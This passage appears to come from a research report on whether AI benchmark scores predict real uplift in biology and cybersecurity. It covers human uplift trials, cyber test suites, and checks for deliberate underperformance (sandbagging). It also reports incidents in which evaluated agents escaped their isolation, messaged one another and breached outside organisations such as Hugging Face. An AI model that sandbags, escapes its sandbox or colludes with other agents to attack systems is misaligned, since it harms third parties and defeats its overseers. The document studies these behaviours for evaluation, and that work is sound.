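| 4. Supply relevant documents | Easy help from a model that can look things up | Finding and combining the documents |
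| 5. Shuffle the options and look for scores below chance | Crude underperformance | Careful imitation of a weaker model |
| 6. Train on a few correct examples and score the other questions | Underperformance of the kind that Taylor and colleagues built | A model that resists such training |
| 7. Ask how the developer trained the model | Known unlearning as an explanation | Undisclosed or accidental suppression |

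The first check takes no extra work, and the last only requires asking a question, which an evaluator can do at any time. The answer affects how much weight to give the other checks. The fourth check matters most when a model scores near chance after filtering, and the sixth matters most when it does so after unlearning.

Trying many settings and keeping the best result biases the score upwards. This errs on the safe side when the test is used to rule out a hazardous capability, but in a ranking it favours whichever model got the most attempts. The evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the settings on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half. Training on examples may also teach a model to exploit cues in the answer options, so a large rise in the score after the sixth check is a reason to repeat the test with the questions removed and only the answer options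 shown.

Outside evaluators often have only the public version of a model, so they can't carry out the second or sixth check without the developer's help. The auditing game suggests that this is a serious limitation, because only training restored the hidden performance of every underperforming model. A low score obtained without training supports the claim that the model did badly under the conditions tested, and the evaluator should list those conditions next to the score. The score could also overpredict harm, because novices may fail to draw out the model's knowledge.

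## Comparing scores with what people achieve in biology

The most direct check on a biology suite is whether people achieve more when they use models that score well on it. Two studies from February 2026 come closest to this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, novices in a laboratory rarely completed a demanding sequence of tasks, and those with AI did so about as often as those with only the internet. In the other, novices working on a computer with AI answered far more biology questions correctly than novices without it.

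### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A randomly chosen 77 could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. All participants worked individually in a laboratory in Massachusetts over 39 four-hour sessions.

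The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting), keep human cells alive (cell culture), assemble DNA (molecular cloning), produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether participants succeeded at all three tasks in the "core sequence" (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

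The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of cloning questions, and ran them without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore a fair test of how much models with high scores on short proxy tests help novices.

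| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

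The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without). But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups were comparable.

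After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting the correct materials. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. These results are not independent, because people must pass the third step of a task to reach the fourth. If AI mainly helped people to get started, the AI group would tend to be ahead at every later step as well. A better summary is the estimated probability that AI helped people get further, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. This is moderately good evidence that AI helped, though probably only modestly.

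### What the null result leaves open

The main result does not show that the models gave no help with the core sequence. The upper limit of the interval, a ratio of 2.62, would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.1, and the experts and superforecasters in a companion forecasting study predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.3. The trial therefore did not rule out an effect as large as people had expected. Because success rates were so low, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more completions in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

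Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant effect run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect. By that standard the laboratory result is reassuring, since the upper end of the interval for the core sequence is well below 5. If a doubling is enough to cause concern, the result is inconclusive. The conclusion therefore depends on the smallest effect that counts as important, which someone has to set and defend before the trial.

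The reassuring result also covers only part of the path to a weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users or models with better tools might achieve more. A large effect would not translate directly into harm, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift.

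The trial provides only one data point on the validity of proxy suites, because everyone in the AI group could switch freely between the same high-scoring models. Measuring a correlation between score and uplift requires several models with different scores. The trial therefore can't show whether a model with half the VCT score would have helped less, or whether a low score is a safe basis for rule-out. It does count against rule-in, because an evaluator who took a score above the expert level on VCT as proof that novices could now do the laboratory work would have expected many more than four people to finish.

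### Novices answering the test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who worked entirely on a computer. It used eight test sets, including VCT, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI developers.

Ten people without a scientific background answered the question sets over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks that involved coding. Each typically did one task, with or without AI. People had up to an hour and a half for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

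Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of accuracies. They report an accuracy of about 5% for the controls, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" in the paper. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as the controls, which is still a large effect.

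AI helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a design task in several parts, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%. Both groups had been given the published paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed help to find it. The gap was much larger on one of the coding tasks, at 77.8% against 16.7%, and nobody in either group scored any points on another.

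### Experts, assisted novices and models on VCT

Without AI, the novices scored 5.1% on VCT and 10.4% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The table compares novices who had AI with experts who did not, and with models working alone.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 22.2% | o3 did better than 94% of experts |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
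| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

The 94% figure is a rank among experts on questions in their own specialties, not a percentage of correct answers. It does not show near-perfect performance, because the experts got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, cites the figure as the reason for asking whether such scores translate into help for novices.

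The comparison with experts is weaker than it seems because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had three to six times as long. The novices' advantage on VCT could also be due to chance. The study used 60 VCT questions, and if each condition produced about 60 answers, the 95% interval around 27.7% is at least ±11 points, which includes the experts' score. The comparison with controls is much stronger, since both conditions had the same time limit and the gap is 22.6 points.

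Novices with AI often did worse than a model on its own. On the molecular biology test, copying the best model's answers would have almost doubled their score. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add particular value on less structured questions, but chance and access to the questions online are simpler explanations. The study used only 18 questions from this exam, and 5 correct answers out of 18 would give a score of 27.8%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 51%. A few participants also found the full questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for this set early.

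Novices' scores on VCT cannot independently validate the test, because they come from the same questions. About 80% of the people with AI asked the models directly for answers to key questions, so their scores are partly the models' own scores, reduced by whatever people failed to ask for or did not believe. The study is good evidence that novices can extract a useful part of a model's knowledge, but it provides no evidence about whether knowing the answers to VCT questions helps anyone at a laboratory bench.

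### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so model strength does not explain the difference. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, which should have made its models more helpful. Converting the main laboratory result to an odds ratio only changes it from 0.79 to 0.78, so the choice of statistic is also not responsible.

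The results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over separate tasks, so every additional correct answer raised the score. Hong and colleagues counted only people who succeeded at three difficult tasks, so a participant who learned cell culture with AI but failed at cloning counted the same as one who never started. When so few people succeed, even a considerable benefit at the earlier stages may not show up in the final count.

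The other obvious explanation is that hands-on work requires skills a model can't convey in text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading about it. But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. The AI group did slightly worse than the controls at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is in analysing sequences and choosing the right DNA fragments.

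That part of the work closely resembles a computer task, and the models often got it wrong. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the controls, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on cloning questions. This suggests that a good score on short cloning questions did not guarantee reliable help with a full cloning task, but the evidence is weak because the interval for cloning is wide enough to include a real benefit.

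Novices also got less out of the models than benchmark questions do. Those questions include the relevant details in technical language, whereas a beginner has to notice what is relevant and describe it. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or the equipment might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Four hours of training beforehand may not have taught participants to ask good questions.

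Novices also have difficulty knowing when to trust the models' answers. On the computer tasks, 83% of the people with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This makes sense on a test where the models know more than the user. In the cloning task, deferring to them would sometimes have led people to order the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models helped them, while the controls became more convinced that AI would have helped.

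The two studies are therefore compatible. A novice with a mid-2025 model could answer many questions that had previously been too hard, and could probably get somewhat further in a laboratory, but seldom finished a long piece of work. The laboratory trial deserves more weight in judging the danger from novices, because its tasks are closer to the work needed to cause harm. Its results might not apply to trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

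### Earlier trials and newer models

Vaccaro and colleagues summarise the earlier public trials, mostly run by AI developers, as uplift ratios, meaning performance with AI divided by performance without it. Most of these trials asked people to write plans or answer questions. A trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks gave a ratio of 0.94, and one by OpenAI with 100 participants gave 1.15. Neither result was statistically significant. The developers published no sample size for several of the other trials, and data are available only for the OpenAI trial.

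Anthropic has come closest to comparing uplift across models. When people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, the uplift ratio was 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 with Claude Opus 4. On a task about reconstructing a virus, it was 1.32 with Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. The ratios rise from older to newer models, as they would if benchmark scores predicted uplift. But three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and nearly any benchmark, including a mathematics test, would rank them the same way.

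Results from separate trials are also hard to combine. Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 on the acquisition task in an earlier Anthropic trial and 1.5 in the later one. That gap was larger than the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 within one trial. A plot of the published ratios against benchmark scores would therefore mix differences between trials with differences between models.

No one, including the AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, appears to have published a trial measuring how much the models released in 2026 help people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite earlier hands-on studies by Anthropic and the institute, but describe such work as rare and very small, short, or both. Amazon's study of Nova 2.0 Lite had many more participants than any of these, but it evaluated only one model.

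The shortage is partly due to timing. METR notes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks and was published about six months later, and two of the companies that supplied its models released new ones before it finished. To apply its results to a current model, an evaluator has to assume how uplift changes with capability, which nobody has measured.

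### Matching proxy tasks to the real ones

Even a perfect trial of harmless tasks leaves a gap between those tasks and the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure this gap. Researchers would describe every task by 18 numbers between 0 and 1, covering the thinking it requires, the fields of knowledge, the resources, and features of the risk such as how easily others could detect it. They would then calculate the similarity between a proxy task p and a target task t:

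Similarity = Σ(w × p × t) / (Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t))

Each sum runs over the 18 features, and w is the weight that experts give a feature in the field concerned. Next, researchers would take many pairs of tasks, measure the uplift on both tasks in each pair, and find out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. A logistic curve would convert similarity into the probability that a proxy is valid:

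P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁ × similarity))

In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy is a plan for making a benign protein from mail-order materials, and the target is a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials. The similarity between the two is 0.78. With β₀ at 0.75 and β₁ at 1.59, the probability that the proxy is valid is 0.88. These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers say the features, weights and parameters still need testing.

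A working version of the illustration would have to solve some problems. With those parameters, a proxy with no similarity to the target would still have a 68% chance of being valid. Doubling every weight would halve the similarity, so the result depends on an arbitrary scale unless researchers fix the scale in advance. The standard for validity is also unsettled. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in the target, which requires a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

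A deeper problem is that researchers can't measure uplift on the dangerous task itself, so they would have to establish the curve on pairs of harmless tasks and assume it also holds when a harmless task is paired with a dangerous one. In the worked example, the two tasks differ most in detectability, reversibility, scale and immediacy, the same features that make one of them safe to study. These features may have little effect on how much a model helps, and if so they should get little weight, but experiments on harmless tasks can't confirm that the effect is small.

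The approach is still useful for choosing and comparing proxies, because researchers would have to state how each task differs from the threat. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, would differ from laboratory work in time horizon, tools and materials, even if they covered the same field of knowledge. The laboratory trial already includes several tasks that researchers could describe in this way and compare with matching test questions.

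### Designing a trial of predictive validity

To estimate how well scores predict uplift, a trial would need to test several models of different strength under one protocol. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. The AI-only condition would show whether a disappointing result came from the model or its users. A model can't do the physical work of a laboratory alone, but researchers could have it choose the materials and write the instructions, then ask experts to grade both.

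They also propose using the uplift ratio as the main measure and raising a warning whenever people succeed with AI at something nobody managed without it. This needs care when numbers are small. If nobody in the control group of the laboratory trial had completed the core sequence, a single success with AI would have made the ratio infinite. In cell culture, 55% of the controls succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Researchers should therefore report both success rates and their difference alongside the ratio.

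The choice of outcome largely determines the cost. For a trial with the standards that Hong and colleagues used (90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level), the approximate number of people needed per group is:

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. Each row of the table represents a doubling.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
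|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
| 15% | 30% | about 130 |
| 30% | 60% | about 43 |

Graded milestones help because some of them will be reached by a moderate share of people. Researchers should place them throughout each task, since Hong and colleagues found that their milestones came too late to separate people who had made substantial early progress from those who had made almost none. A larger pilot study would show which parts of a task are difficult. In the trial, 18.4% of the controls succeeded at cloning, compared with the 58.5% predicted from the pilot. Researchers should still record whether people finish the task, because a model that helps them start may not help them finish.

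The number of models matters as much as the number of people. Suppose a trial with six models found a correlation of 0.80 between suite score and success rate. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.03 to 0.98, so the trial could not rule out a correlation of zero. With 12 models and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.42 to 0.94. Assigning 43 people to each of the 12 models and another 43 to a control group would require about 560 participants, more than three times as many as in the laboratory trial.

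Even that calculation is optimistic, because each group's success rate is uncertain. With 43 people per group and success rates around 45%, each rate would have a standard error of about 7.6 points. If the true rates differed between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to an observed correlation of about 0.64 on average. With 12 models, the interval around 0.64 would run from 0.10 to 0.89. A trial of this size could show that a suite has some predictive value, but it could not establish a cut-off with any precision.

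The choice of models matters as much as their number. If the researchers took 12 ordinary models, from weak to strong, the suite might predict uplift only because it reflects general ability. They should include some pairs with similar general ability but different suite scores, such as a model and a version of it whose developer filtered virology out of the training data. They also need weak models, since a trial of leading models alone can't test whether a low score justifies rule-out. They should fix the suite's cut-off and settings before the trial begins.

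Each participant should use one assigned model throughout. Letting people choose, as both 2026 studies did, is more realistic, but then researchers can't link an outcome to a model's score. For short questions, a study would need fewer participants if each person alternated between models, as Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between AI and no AI. This would work badly in a laboratory, because someone who has learned cell culture with one model keeps the skill when switching to the next.

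Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for their result, that benchmarks overstate what models can do for novices and that their participants used the models poorly, and say future studies need to separate the two. Some groups could receive much more training in using the models. If trained users achieved much more with the same model, a validation study based on beginners would underestimate the danger as people become used to AI.

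Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of such trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift within days, and run a human trial only when the forecast exceeded a threshold or as an occasional check. But with 12 models, the regression could include only one or two benchmarks before it started to fit noise. It would also have to extrapolate, since new models are usually stronger than the ones it was fitted on. Regression failed badly at the much easier task of predicting stronger models' full benchmark scores from a sample of questions.

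Repeating the trial would keep the regression up to date, provided that each new trial included at least one model from the previous one. Differences in the shared model's results would show how much of any change came from different participants, staff or equipment. Developers would need to keep old models available, including the versions without safeguards, until the next trial is complete.

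## Comparing scores with longer tests and incidents in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the field in which researchers can most easily compare short tests with something close to the real harm. Evaluators can't run a biological attack to check what a VCT score means, but they can legally have a model attack their own network with the same techniques as a real intruder. They can then reset the network and repeat the attack with every new model, without needing volunteers.

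### From quiz questions to simulated networks

Cyber evaluators use five main kinds of test. The table orders them from the least to the most like an attack.

| Kind of test | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Cybersecurity part of WMDP | Choose one of four answers |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | Cybench (40 tasks) | Break into a small target and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag" |
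| Reproduction of known vulnerabilities | CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | Make a program crash, given a description of its flaw |
| Exploit development | ExploitBench (41 flaws), ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Use a known flaw to run code of the attacker's choice |
| Simulated networks, or cyber ranges | "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | Carry an attack across several machines from start to finish |

Li and colleagues' quiz includes 410 questions on assembly code, 380 on program functions and 300 on network packets. Many of these require practical analysis as well as recall, but the model never has to act on its answers.

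A flag is easy to score, but a model can sometimes get it without the exploitation that the exercise is meant to test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced what six models did on four sets of exercises. On Cybench, the median model recovered the flag in 36% of runs, but only 62% of the recovered flags were genuine successes, so about 22% of runs ended in a genuine success. On two of the other sets, 81% and 86% of the recovered flags were genuine. Such shortcuts cause false alarms, as cues in the answer options do on a quiz.

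The middle levels have scoring problems too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run their own code. This caps the score a model can reach, so an evaluator who set the cut-off at 75% would never flag any model.

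### AISI's short tasks and simulated networks

AISI has published results for both short tasks and simulated networks. The short tasks are self-contained problems in areas such as web exploitation, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

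In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Time horizons would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

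AISI could not tell by how much, because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. If a model never fails, its results can show the minimum length of its time horizon but not the maximum.

The simulated networks were harder. One range, The Last Ones, starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of a whole corporate network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first results for Mythos Preview, and the later post on time horizons adds results for a newer version of the model.

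| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete runs on The Last Ones | Complete runs on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten runs each, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 completions would appear about 37% of the time even if the two models were equally good. The three completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

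### Whether the short tasks predicted the order and the jump

The short suite was a rough guide to results on the longer test. It put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far above the earlier trend, and both went on to finish The Last Ones, which Opus 4.6 had not finished. But the suite could not separate the two strongest models, and the February trend had not led anyone to expect models this strong so soon.

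Saturation caused similar confusion elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, some people doubted that Mythos Preview was a large advance because GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks. Scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, and some evaluators had tested an early version of the model that really was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure its abilities. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out soon afterwards and showed a clear gap.

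Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This is good evidence of a jump, but it can't show that short tests predict long ones, because the index includes both the short exercises and AISI's simulated networks.

Neither AISI nor Epoch AI reports a correlation between the levels across many models in these analyses. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) comes close, with scores for 10 models on 23 tasks. Most of the tasks separated strong models from weak ones along a single dimension. Tasks with similar content also tended to rank the models in a similar order, but the association was only moderate (0.516), so overlapping content is unlikely to fully explain the similar rankings. These findings suggest that results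 at one level would carry over to another when the models differ widely, but also that the tests are weak measures of specific cyber skills, the same problem that general ability causes for WMDP.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, in which Meta assesses one of its open models, gives results at three levels for the same four models. The third level uses ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box.

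| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench tasks solved | Hack The Box steps completed | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% | 0 of 10 |

The rank correlation is 0.80 between the quiz and the Hack The Box steps, but −0.95 between the quiz and Cybench. There are only four models, and chance could easily explain a gap between 7 and 11 solved tasks, so the negative correlation is not enough to conclude that knowledge harms a model's performance on exercises. Meta's team also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described how to solve an exercise without trying it, which may have lowered its score.

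The last two columns are more informative. The models completed about half of the steps but did not fully compromise any machine. Even the share of steps overstates their ability, because the evaluators described the types of vulnerability in advance, supplied the result whenever a model failed a step, and counted the best of ten attempts. Partial credit at this level is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can complete an attack.

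*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop. Leading models scored about 70% on security knowledge but 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack opponents and defend their own systems at the same time. The researchers conclude that knowledge does not imply the ability to attack or defend. A knowledge score can't prove ability, but a lower average on a harder test doesn't show that the first test predicts badly. A class might average 70% on a theory exam and 30% on a practical one even if the students ranked in the same order on both.

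Bengio and colleagues give a stronger example, an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional competition. Anyone who used the first result to judge the system's danger to well-protected companies would have been badly wrong.

### Why success on single steps may not add up

An attack can fail at any step, so a model that is good at every step may still seldom finish. Suppose an attack has n steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, the steps are independent, and the first failure ends the run. Then:

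Chance of finishing = pⁿ

Average number of steps completed = p × (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

For an attack of 32 steps, the results are:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 97.6% | 46% | 22.0 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Small differences between models at each step become large over the whole attack. Scores of 95% and 99% on a short test both look excellent, but the second model finishes the long test almost four times as often.

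The formula also helps explain the jump on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview averaged 22, which corresponds to about 97.6%. An evaluator would need roughly 1,000 independent single-step tasks per model to detect a difference that small with 80% power. Few suites have that many tasks, so evaluators using short tasks could miss a modest improvement that lets a model sometimes finish a long test it could never finish before.

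The fit is only rough. By this calculation, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none. Mythos Preview should have finished about 46%, but it finished 30%. With ten runs each, chance could explain both shortfalls, or the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

Unequal steps can make the estimate far too high. Suppose a model succeeds 99.9% of the time on 31 steps and 10% of the time on the remaining step. Its average success rate is 97%, which suggests that it finishes 39% of attacks, but it finishes fewer than 10%. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in this way. It got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the attempt did not test its ability to attack such equipment.

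Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. A model that notices a failed command can try something else, and the attack continues. If it recovers from a share r of its failures, then:

Effective success at each step = p + (1 − p) × r

A model that succeeds at 95% of steps on the first try and recovers from 80% of its failures completes 99% of steps overall. Recovery raises its chance of finishing the attack from 19% to 72%. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps on the first try and recovers from 95% of its failures also completes 99%. A test that allows one answer per question would give these two models very different scores, although they would finish the attack equally often.

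Quizzes don't measure how well a model recovers from errors. Capture-the-flag exercises measure some of this, because a model can run many commands before it submits a flag, but an early mistake doesn't affect its work for long. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems lost track of their progress in long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Within months, Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack alone. AISI does not report recovery separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer errors and how much from better recovery. Evaluators could find out by planting a failure in the middle of a short exercise and recording what the model does next.

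### Incidents in real systems

In 2026, models also entered real systems while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* cites a recent intrusion, in which an autonomous swarm crossed several security boundaries over several days, as evidence that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

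Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported. These cases are direct evidence of the hazardous capability outside a laboratory, and biology has no such evidence.

In screening terms, the incidents involved hazardous models of a kind that published tests had already caught. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Epoch AI takes these figures from Anthropic's June announcement of Mythos 5, which came several weeks before the company disclosed the breaches. AISI had concluded in its first report on Mythos Preview that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. In February, OpenAI had put one of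 its models in its "High" category for cyber risk.

They can't provide a sensitivity or a specificity, however, because an incident requires more than capability. In their discussion of loss of control, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully and from the opportunities its environment gives it. The expected number of break-ins can be split up in the same way:

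Incidents = runs × chance of access × chance of an attempt, given access × chance of success, given an attempt

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 test runs, 1% of them accidentally have access to outside systems, the model attacks in 20% of those, and 30% of its attacks succeed. The expected number of incidents is 0.6. A model that succeeded twice as often but had access half as often would have the same expected number, so incident counts don't rank models by capability.

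In these incidents, much of the models' access and inclination to attack came from the tests, because developers had told the models to attack something and faults in the isolation put real systems within reach. Developers also do the most cyber testing on their strongest models, so those models would probably cause more incidents even if weaker ones could have done the same. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. If neither ever breaks into a system, that may be because the models lack the ability, as their scores suggest, or because they never had an opportunity.

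Criminals can supply the inclination and access needed for an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe a case from November 2025 in which a developer found that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. A test of the model alone could have correctly classified it as unable to complete an attack, even though it could help people carry one out.

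The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in short suites, which usually score one agent at a time. A per-agent success rate is weak evidence of what hundreds of agents can do when they share what they find. Evaluators who want to rule out an attack by a swarm should include at least one test that uses one.

Records of newly found software flaws offer another, much less clear outside check. Someone has to find a flaw before an attacker can exploit it, and Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The access came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the companies may have searched much harder. In the heavily audited program curl, Mythos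 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The records are consistent with a large improvement in finding flaws, but older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget.

### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI lists several ways in which its simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The simulated networks lack active defenders and common defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. They are also small, and the model starts with access to them. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

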